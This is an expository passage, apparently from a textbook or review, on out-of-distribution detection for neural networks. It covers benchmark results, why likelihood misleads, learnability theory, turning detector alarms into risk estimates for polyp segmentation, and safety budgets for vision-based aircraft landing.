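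AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. Many papers therefore also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which pictures count as positives. If ordinary pictures are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of OOD pictures that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. If OOD pictures are the positives, it is the share of ordinary pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD ones. The results below use the first meaning, for which "miss rate" is a clearer name.

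A mistake in setting up a test can distort the results more than a poor uncertainty score does. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the network had been trained on memos, so the detector's correct answers were scored as errors. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of picture collections found no sign that this mistake is widespread. It flagged one pair, which is hard for other reasons.

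### Results on ImageNet

Most large tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection with 1,000 classes, as the ordinary data. Researchers call OOD pictures "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier that labels 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. The table gives the best result on each collection.

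| OOD pictures | Usual label | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O (assorted objects) | far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO (checked by hand) | near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | near | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The labels "near" and "far" predict only roughly how hard unfamiliar pictures are to detect. The Textures dataset is labeled far, but its pictures are harder to detect than those in NINCO, which is labeled near. Researchers also disagree about the labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, while others list them as far.

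The hardest pictures come from ImageNet itself. When annotators rechecked its 50,000 validation pictures, they could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these show something outside the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. More than half show something closely related to the class on their original label. People had already mislabelled these pictures, which helps to explain the high miss rate. With only 655 pictures, the miss rate is uncertain by up to 3.9 percentage points either way, much less than the gap to the other collections.

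A detector with an AUROC of 84% can still miss most OOD pictures, and most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are OOD and as hard to detect as these. At a miss rate of 65%, the detector catches 35 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 ordinary pictures.

An engineer should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. First, Rozumnyi and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best of the 21 detectors for each collection, whereas an engineer has to choose one without knowing which unfamiliar objects will turn up. Second, EVA02-L had probably seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, because it also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that is the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues observed a sudden jump in AUROC for networks with this advantage.

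Many older out-of-distribution collections mistakenly include objects that belong to ImageNet's classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score. On a cleaned set of 2,715 pictures from 11 such collections, the miss rate was 12.2%.

A detector that works well on one kind of unfamiliar picture can work poorly on another. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists AUROCs for several of the older scores on ResNet-50, an older network design. On textures, the basic Mahalanobis distance reaches 89.8%, compared with 88.7% for energy and 82.4% for the highest softmax probability. On iNaturalist, it reaches only 63.7%, compared with 90.6% for energy and 88.4% for the softmax score. Newer versions of the Mahalanobis distance, which first scale all feature lists to the same length, gave the best miss rates for several collections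 in the table above.

How well detectors built on vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures, perform also depends on the type of unfamiliar picture. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO for one such detector. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best vision-language detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested missed 51% of the unfamiliar pictures.

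### Why likelihood misleads

A generative model seems to offer a more direct solution, because it estimates how probable each picture is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, which can calculate the density of any picture exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it SVHN's photographs of house numbers.

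The measure was bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464, and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. With 3,072 values per picture, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house-number picture therefore has a density more than 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

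A simple distribution shows how this is possible. Suppose each sample consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But the squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 units away. About 95% of samples lie between 54 and 57 units from the centre. The density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times lower than at the centre, but the volume is so much larger that this region contains nearly all the probability.

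Halving every number in a typical sample is like reducing the contrast of a photograph. The new point is 27.7 units from the centre and has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher, although the distribution would practically never produce it. House-number pictures resemble this faded photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues trace their high likelihood partly to the fact that they vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs.

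One remedy is to check whether a picture's density is typical instead of whether it is high. The typical set contains the points whose value of −log p(x) is close to the distribution's average. For the normal distribution over the 3,072 numbers, this is the thin shell about 55 units from the centre. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) builds a detector on this idea for diffusion models, which many image generators use. For the same normal distribution, its statistic reduces to the squared distance from the centre divided by 3,072, which is about 1 for typical samples, 0.25 for the faded one and 0 at the centre. On four picture collections, the detector was nearly as accurate as the most accurate diffusion-based detectors and used about a tenth of the computation.

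Li and colleagues point out that typicality depends on what the user measures. The point where all 3,072 numbers equal 1 passes the distance test, because its distance from the centre is exactly √3,072. But the average of 3,072 random numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so this point's average of 1 is 55 standard deviations too high. A test based on the average would reject this point and accept the centre, which the distance test rejects.

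### Changing the coordinates

These failures might come from imperfect models, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a perfect model has the same problem. A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it changes when the coordinates stretch or squeeze the space. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of a single coordinate, then

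$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose the brightness x of a scene lies between 0 and 1 and has density p(x) = 2x. The table gives the densities of a bright scene (x = 0.9) and a dim one (x = 0.3) when different programs store brightness as x, x² or x⁴.

| Stored value | Density formula | Bright scene | Dim scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| x² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²) | 0.62 | 5.6 |

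The probability density at the bright scene is three times that at the dim scene in the original coordinate, equal to it after squaring the coordinate, and one-ninth of it after raising the coordinate to the fourth power, even though the scenes and their frequencies have not changed. A detector that flags low density would therefore flag the dim scene first with one file format and the bright scene first with another.

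Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution, which makes typicality tests fail too.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates affects both in the same way. The best possible score is the density of the OOD pictures divided by that of the ordinary ones:

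$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)}$$

Nobody knows the numerator of this ratio, the density of the unfamiliar pictures. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that if out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant and ordinary density gives the best possible ranking. The likelihood score therefore implicitly assumes that OOD pictures are spread uniformly. This assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, because inputs spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x⁴.

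Järve and colleagues suggest that the assumption may suit a classifier's features better than raw pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and used its densities to detect pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The AUROC was 0.869, and it was 0.731 when they swapped the two collections. These results are competitive with other detectors, but the method still misses many near-OOD pictures.

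### When a detector can learn its task

The assumption about OOD inputs is unavoidable in theory too. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues formalised the problem as one in which a learning program receives examples of ordinary inputs only, then must tell them from OOD inputs in a mixture of both. They proved that this is impossible under several sets of assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), a longer treatment, notes that some of these assumptions may not hold in practice and gives conditions under which learning succeeds.

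No detector can always be right if the same input can come from both the ordinary and the out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning can fail even when the two never overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Every new picture differs slightly from all the training pictures, so a detector must accept some inputs that were not in its training data. If the only assumption is that ordinary and OOD inputs never coincide, the OOD inputs could lie in any gap between the training pictures, however small.

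Further assumptions can make the task learnable. In some cases, a user can work out beforehand how many training examples are enough. In others, a detector will succeed if given enough examples, but the number depends on the unknown distribution.

| What is known about the inputs | Can a detector learn? | Is a sufficient number of examples known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD inputs do not overlap | Not in general | – |
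| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the width of the ordinary region has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one kind has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the ordinary region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions | – |
| As in the previous row, and the ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No |

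When the gap is known, the detector accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any situation consistent with the training examples. Since OOD inputs are always more than τ away from ordinary ones, a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ does this by accepting any input within τ of a training example and rejecting the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the ordinary region.

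Filling that region may take an impossible number of examples, because the feature space has too many dimensions to cover cell by cell. Even ResNet-18, a small standard network, has 512 features. Real features occupy only a small part of this space, which is probably why nearest-neighbour detectors work at all, but we can't calculate the required number from the theorem without knowing how small that part is. The gap is also an assumption about unseen objects. It is plausible when a classifier of household objects is shown plants, but much less so when a classifier trained on other fish is shown a Denison barb.

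### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues make the broader objection that feature-based and softmax scores don't measure what a user wants to know, which is whether a picture comes from a different distribution. A feature-based score measures whether the picture's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the choice between known labels is close. Neither score has to change when a new kind of object appears, because a classifier only needs features that separate the classes it was trained on.

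A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy, and was then shown dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

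Softmax scores also wrongly mark some ordinary pictures as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network is uncertain. When Li and colleagues used softmax scores to distinguish these photographs from the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A simple linear classifier, trained on both ordinary and OOD examples to test how much information the features contain, did far better than the detectors, which use only ordinary data. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them without knowing which OOD inputs will turn up. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests with documents, text and pictures.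 A linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

The linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, even for the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on a huge collection of internet pictures. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any feature-based method.

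Training a network on examples of unfamiliar objects helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar objects it meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of pictures from outside its classes. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

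The best reply is that these results show a lack of information about the alternatives, which broader training can partly supply. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. The vision-language detectors of Rozumnyi and colleagues show how much it could help. These compare a picture with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with a list of other names, and calculate

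$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x,t)}$$

where a(x,t) is large if the picture x matches the name t. A low score means that the picture fits the other names better. This is close to the density ratio, with the list of names standing in for the unknown OOD distribution.

The miss rate on the 655 hard pictures depended heavily on the choice of names. With names from a general dictionary, chosen to be unlike the known classes, eight models missed an average of 74.6%. When a language model listed close relatives of each known class, the average fell to 58.6%. With the correct names of the 655 objects, it fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed only 6.0%. The models' features therefore contain most of the information needed to recognise these pictures as unfamiliar. No real detector can have the list of correct names, but a longer and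 better list of likely objects should achieve part of this reduction.

A safety engineer can also dispute the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, since the failure probability counts wrong outputs. An alarm on a photograph with several objects is an error in an OOD test, but it may be useful if the network is likely to choose the wrong one. Softmax scores are better at predicting mistakes than at recognising new distributions, so part of the criticism is weaker when the goal is to avoid mistakes. The dogs are a problem under either goal, because the network labels them confidently and wrongly. Their features match those of cats, so no threshold on those features can reject the dogs without also rejecting the cats.

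## A network that outlines polyps: turning detector alarms into a risk estimate

A polyp is a growth on the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors search for polyps with a camera on a flexible tube, and a neural network can help by outlining them in the picture. The outlines often get worse when the pictures come from another hospital's equipment. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, tested a network that outlined 90% of polyps acceptably in pictures like its training data, but only 33% in a collection called ETIS-Larib. A hospital would like to know the percentage for its own patients without paying doctors to redraw every outline.

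Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can help with this, even though a single alarm is weak evidence. If engineers know how often the detector errs, they can correct the alarm count, much as epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues combine the corrected count with the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures and on shifted ones, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

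### The event tree

An event tree starts from an event and branches into its possible consequences, whereas a fault tree works back from a hazard to its causes. Here the branches depend on whether the picture is shifted, whether the detector raises an alarm, and whether the network's output is correct. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities of the branches along it.

Suppose 20% of pictures are shifted. The detector flags 90% of those (its true positive rate) and passes 95% of ordinary pictures (its true negative rate). The network is right on 90% of ordinary pictures and 60% of shifted ones, whether or not the detector flags them.

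| Picture | Detector | Probability | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No alarm | 76% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary | Alarm | 4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Shifted | Alarm | 18% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Shifted | No alarm | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The "right" column adds up to an accuracy of 84%. If nobody acts on the alarms, the middle branching makes no difference, and the calculation shortens to

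$$A = (1-s)\,A_0 + s\,A_1$$

where s is the share of shifted pictures, and A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies on ordinary and shifted pictures.

To estimate risk instead of accuracy, engineers give each path a cost. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use illustrative figures based on American medical costs. The examination costs $635, and a polyp that the network misses adds $6,100 over the patient's lifetime, making $6,735. After an alarm, a doctor takes over. That costs $1,955, which includes the chance that the doctor misses the polyp too, or $1,905 if the network would have been wrong, because the picture is then useful for retraining. With the probabilities in the table, the expected cost is

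$$0.696 \times 635 + 0.084 \times 6{,}735 + 0.144 \times 1{,}955 + 0.076 \times 1{,}905 \approx \$1{,}434$$

per patient. Without the detector it would be 635 + 0.16 × 6,100 = $1,611.

### Correcting the alarm rate

Engineers can measure the detector's rates and the network's two accuracies before deployment, using labelled pictures. The share of shifted pictures changes during use, so the program has to estimate it from the alarms. Alarms come from shifted pictures that the detector catches and from ordinary pictures that it wrongly flags:

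$$\text{alarm rate} = s \times \text{TPR} + (1-s)(1-\text{TNR})$$

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Collecting the terms in s gives (1 − TNR) + s(TPR + TNR − 1) on the right-hand side, and therefore

$$s = \frac{\text{alarm rate} - (1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. If the detector above flags 8% of pictures, the estimated share is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.85 = 3.5%, which implies that more than half of the alarms are false.

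Now suppose the hospital buys a new camera, and the detector flags only half of its pictures. If the alarm rate is still 8%, the actual share is 0.03/0.45 = 6.7%. The program still uses the old true positive rate, so it reports 3.5%, and the hospital can't detect the mistake from the alarms alone.

The estimate also has ordinary sampling error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance when the test's rates are themselves estimates:

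$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{s^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m} + \frac{(1-s)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{r}\right]$$

Here a is the alarm rate, n is the number of pictures in use, and m and r are the numbers of shifted and ordinary pictures used earlier to measure the detector. With n = 1,000, m = 200 and r = 1,000, the 3.5% has a 95% margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues apply the formula to a moving window of recent pictures. A longer window reduces the margin but takes longer to reflect a change.

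Edwards and colleagues' medical example shows how fragile the result can be. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from the study that measured the test's accuracy. That study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had, the corrected estimate would have been about −1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that negative estimates are common with this method.

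### Rare shifts

The correction becomes unreliable when shifted pictures are rare. If one picture in 10,000 is shifted, the detector's alarm rate is 5.0085%, nearly all of it false alarms, and the formula returns the correct 0.01% only if the engineers know the detector's rates exactly. If the true negative rate is 95% but they believe it is 95.1%, the estimate becomes 0.13%, and if they believe it is 94.9%, the estimate becomes −0.11%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the true negative rate therefore moves the estimate by about twelve times the true share.

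Estimating the share of shifted pictures to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, would require measuring the true negative rate on about 2.5 billion ordinary pictures, even if everything else were known exactly. Having people look at 3.8 million pictures from actual use and count the shifted ones would be less work. Alarm counts can help detect that a tenth of the pictures have changed, but they can't establish that a dangerous kind of input is extremely rare.

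### Five simulated deployments

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, each divided into groups of pictures from different settings. They trained a network on one group and treated the others as shifted. The last column shows the average of the true positive and true negative rates for the best detector out of up to six.

| Data set | What differs between groups | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | Detector |
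|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Setting, such as grass or water | 93% | 24–27% | 90% |
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | Camera | 87% | 31% | 89% |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 43% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home | Style, such as clip art | 39% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps | Hospital and equipment | 90% | 33–74% | 75% |

A polyp outline counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is more than half the total area the two cover.

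To simulate use, they built streams of batches of 1 to 64 pictures. Each batch was either all ordinary or all shifted, and they varied the probability of a shifted batch from 0 to 1. They used some shifted groups to set the method's accuracy figures and others to test it. They compared the method with ordinary evaluation, which reports the accuracy on unshifted validation pictures regardless of what happens later.

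The method's accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. This was often at least ten times better than ordinary evaluation when shifts were frequent, but usually no better when they were rare. In the event tree, the error of ordinary evaluation is the share of shifted pictures times the drop in accuracy on them, so rare shifts produce little error. If 1% of pictures are shifted and accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on those pictures, the error is 0.003, which is smaller than the method's typical error.

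Pooling the evidence from a batch of 64 pictures makes detection easier, but only if the pictures all come from the same source. When the researchers mixed ordinary and shifted pictures within batches, large batches gave worse estimates than single pictures. Batching therefore suits consecutive video frames, but it may not suit pictures that many hospitals send to one server.

The weakest detector was the one for Office-Home. The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.22 for that detector, so it multiplies any error in the alarm rate by about 4.5, compared with 1.25 for NICO++. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also chose the best detector for each data set by its results on that data set, which a hospital can't do for pictures it hasn't yet seen.

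### When to hand over to a doctor

The polyp costs are meant to help decide whether to use the network at all. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues set the highest tolerable cost at $1,925 per patient, their figure for having a doctor handle every case manually. In their simulation, the network without a detector exceeded this cost when more than about 40% of pictures were shifted. With a detector that called in a doctor, the network stayed within this cost until about 90% were shifted.

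The 40% limit depends heavily on which hospital the pictures come from. Without a detector, the network is worth using as long as 635 + 6,100 × (1 − A) is below 1,925, which requires an accuracy, A, of at least 78.9%. If the shifted pictures resemble ETIS-Larib, accuracy drops below that when only 20% of pictures are shifted. The limit is 70% if they resemble EndoCV2020, another collection in the test, on which the network was right 74% of the time. When a large share of the pictures was shifted, the estimated cost without a detector was also well below the true cost, so a hospital relying on the estimate might keep using the network for too long.

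The tree can also guide development. In this example, raising the detector's accuracy lowered the expected cost more than raising the network's accuracy by the same amount. That result depends on rough prices. The calculation leaves out patients without polyps, because the collections consist of pictures of polyps. It also assigns a badly drawn outline the full cost of a missed polyp, although a bad outline may still direct the doctor to the right place.

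### Detection rates for shifts nobody has seen

The correction assumes that the detector's true positive and true negative rates stay the same in use. This is safer to assume for the true negative rate, which engineers can measure on plenty of ordinary pictures and which varied little in the tests. The true positive rate carried over well between groups in NICO++ and CCT but poorly in Office-Home. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that they did not see detectors failing to generalise across shifts on their benchmarks, but the Office-Home result looks like such a failure. In a separate paper, *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues found that the best alarm threshold for one type and severity of shift may not suit another.

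If engineers could tell from the scores which kind of shift had occurred, they could use the true positive rate for that kind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores of several kinds of unfamiliar picture for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores overlapped so much that even a classifier trained on labelled examples had trouble telling the kinds apart. Flipped and deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored closer to ordinary ones than butterflies or handwritten digits did, so a detector calibrated on butterflies would probably catch fewer flipped or altered pictures than expected.

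Medical pictures can cause a worse failure. *SABRE* (2026) reports that several detectors that worked on everyday photographs scored ordinary tissue as more unusual than real outliers. If a detector flags 5% of ordinary pictures but only 2% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up a tenth of the total, the alarm rate falls to 4.7%. The formula with the old rates then puts the new kind's share slightly below zero, and the hospital would conclude that nothing had changed.

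One precaution is to use a range for each rate. *From Alarms to Probabilities* does this for the false positive rate of human reviewers who judge vibration recordings from industrial machines. Before applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to their verdicts, it assumes a rate of 5–10% for groups of mostly clear cases and 15–30% for a group with many difficult ones. If the polyp detector's true positive rate is between 50% and 90% and its true negative rate is between 94% and 96%, an alarm rate of 8% gives an estimated share between 2.4% and 8.7%. This range reflects uncertainty that a single estimate of 3.5% leaves out, but somebody still has to justify its limits.

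An error in the share affects the accuracy estimate less. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, mistaking a share of 6.7% for 3.5% raises the estimate only from 88.0% to 88.9%.

### Accuracy on shifts nobody has seen

The other assumption is that the network will be about as accurate on future shifted pictures as on past ones. If the estimated share of shifted pictures is right, the method's error is that share times the difference between the network's accuracy on past and new shifted pictures. The method is therefore more accurate than ordinary evaluation only if the network's accuracy on new shifted pictures is closer to its accuracy on past shifted pictures than to its accuracy on ordinary ones.

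The polyp collections provide an example of each outcome. Suppose half the new pictures are shifted, and the engineers calibrated the tree on EndoCV2020, where accuracy is 74%. The estimated overall accuracy is then 82%. If the shifted pictures are like ETIS-Larib, the true accuracy is 61.5%, so the estimate is far too high but still closer than the 90% from ordinary evaluation. If the engineers instead calibrated on ETIS-Larib and the shifted pictures are like EndoCV2020, the estimate is 61.5% and the true accuracy is 82%, so the 90% from ordinary evaluation is closer.

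*Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* predicts the size of the network's error directly from the kind of score that detectors use, instead of using one accuracy for all shifted pictures. A mild shift and a severe one therefore get different predictions. The researchers fitted the prediction model to artificially altered pictures and tested it on real shifts. For polyps, it predicted the overlap between outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.03. But the method still depends on the relationship between score and error holding for new pictures.

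### What unlabelled pictures cannot reveal

Every method needs some assumption of this kind. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and of the new pictures isn't enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new pictures. The assumptions must also fix how the new pictures relate to their labels.

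Unlabelled images alone may not show whether a network's accuracy has risen or fallen. Suppose a network calls every red patch a polyp and every pale patch healthy. In the old data, half the patches are polyps, 90% of polyps are red and 30% of healthy patches are red. The network is right 80% of the time, and 60% of patches are red. At a new hospital, 78% are red. If patches of each colour are as likely to be polyps as before (covariate shift), accuracy falls to 78%. If polyps have become more common but look the same (label shift), they now make up 80% of patches and accuracy rises to 86%. The unlabelled pictures are identical in both cases. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't settle which explanation is true without a link between the old and new data. *Counterfactual Model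 Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that needs no shifted pictures for calibration. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old pictures below it equals the network's known error rate. The share of new pictures below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on new pictures. If the network errs on 10% of old pictures, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it, and if 25% of new pictures then fall below it, the estimated error rate is 25%. In their tests, this was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. The method works when confidence falls as mistakes increase, so it would fail on the dogs that a classifier confidently labels as cats.

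Simply averaging a network's confidence usually overestimates its performance. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each class and combine several scores in a tool called MOVAL. Its estimates of classification accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For outlines in three-dimensional medical scans, its estimates of a standard overlap score were off by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 16.1. But when a test contained only the two rarest classes from training, correcting each class separately still left an average error of 21.7 points. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or site and warn that it may fail if the patients or the labelling rules change too.

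*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) instead compares a radar network's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Most of its estimation errors were below 0.1, but the comparison could be misleading if the real mix of targets changes.

For severe shifts, the MOVAL paper recommends checking a small labelled sample. If the network's true accuracy at a hospital is 82%, doctors can estimate it to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, by checking 400 randomly chosen pictures. This requires no assumption about the type of shift and is as precise as many of the label-free estimates. The result holds only for the period the pictures came from. The hospital could use alarm counts to decide when to repeat the check, but a shift that the detector misses would not trigger a new one.

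## Vision-based aircraft landing: stating the permitted conditions and monitoring for departures

In vision-based landing, a program works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera picture. Dario and colleagues studied the first step, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway. A crew about to land needs to know within seconds whether to trust the box, so the network needs monitors that accept or reject each picture as it arrives.

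The operational design domain (ODD) has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the approach must take place in clear daylight, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits the distance to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (150 metres to 5.6 km). It also limits the vertical and sideways angles of the path and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

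The pictures come from LARD, a public collection whose training pictures are all synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training pictures, 7,868 (64%) lie inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 of the pictures they kept, which show 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, which show five different runways, for validation.

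### From the aircraft's failure rate to the network's

Aviation rules limit how often a failure may happen according to the harm it could do. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. For large airliners, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major failure, once in ten million for a hazardous one and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Sending the autopilot a wrong runway position just above the ground would probably fall under one of the stricter limits.

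Engineers use a fault tree to divide such a limit among the parts of a system, as for the underwater robot. Traditionally, they assign failure rates only to hardware. For software, they follow development procedures that become stricter as the possible harm increases. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the use of failure rates to a neural network. Its example is a simpler task than landing, in which the network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis so that the system can warn a distracted crew.

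1. A faulty warning counts as a minor failure, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
3. The camera supplies 12 pictures in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.
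4. If the network misses the sign in each picture independently with probability p, the system misses it with probability

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the system's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000, at p = 0.124. Pai requires the network to miss no more than one picture in ten (p = 0.1), which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and is within the limit.

Pai also works out how many test pictures would confirm this. For the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one (half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124) with a probability of 99.9%, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality requires

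$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393$$

independent pictures from a representative distribution.

As with the robot's video, consecutive pictures are not independent, so Pai concludes that engineers may use the formula to set the requirement but not to verify it. For example, if low sun blinds the network throughout one approach in 1,000, its miss rate per picture rises by only 0.001, but the system misses at least 1 in 1,000 signs, five times the permitted rate. Testers would have to check whole approaches, and by the rule of three they would need about 15,000 without a missed sign.

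For a function limited to one failure in a billion hours, the same rule requires three billion failure-free hours of testing. Nobody can run a test that long, so other parts of the aircraft have to catch most of the network's errors.

### Three monitors for three kinds of bad picture
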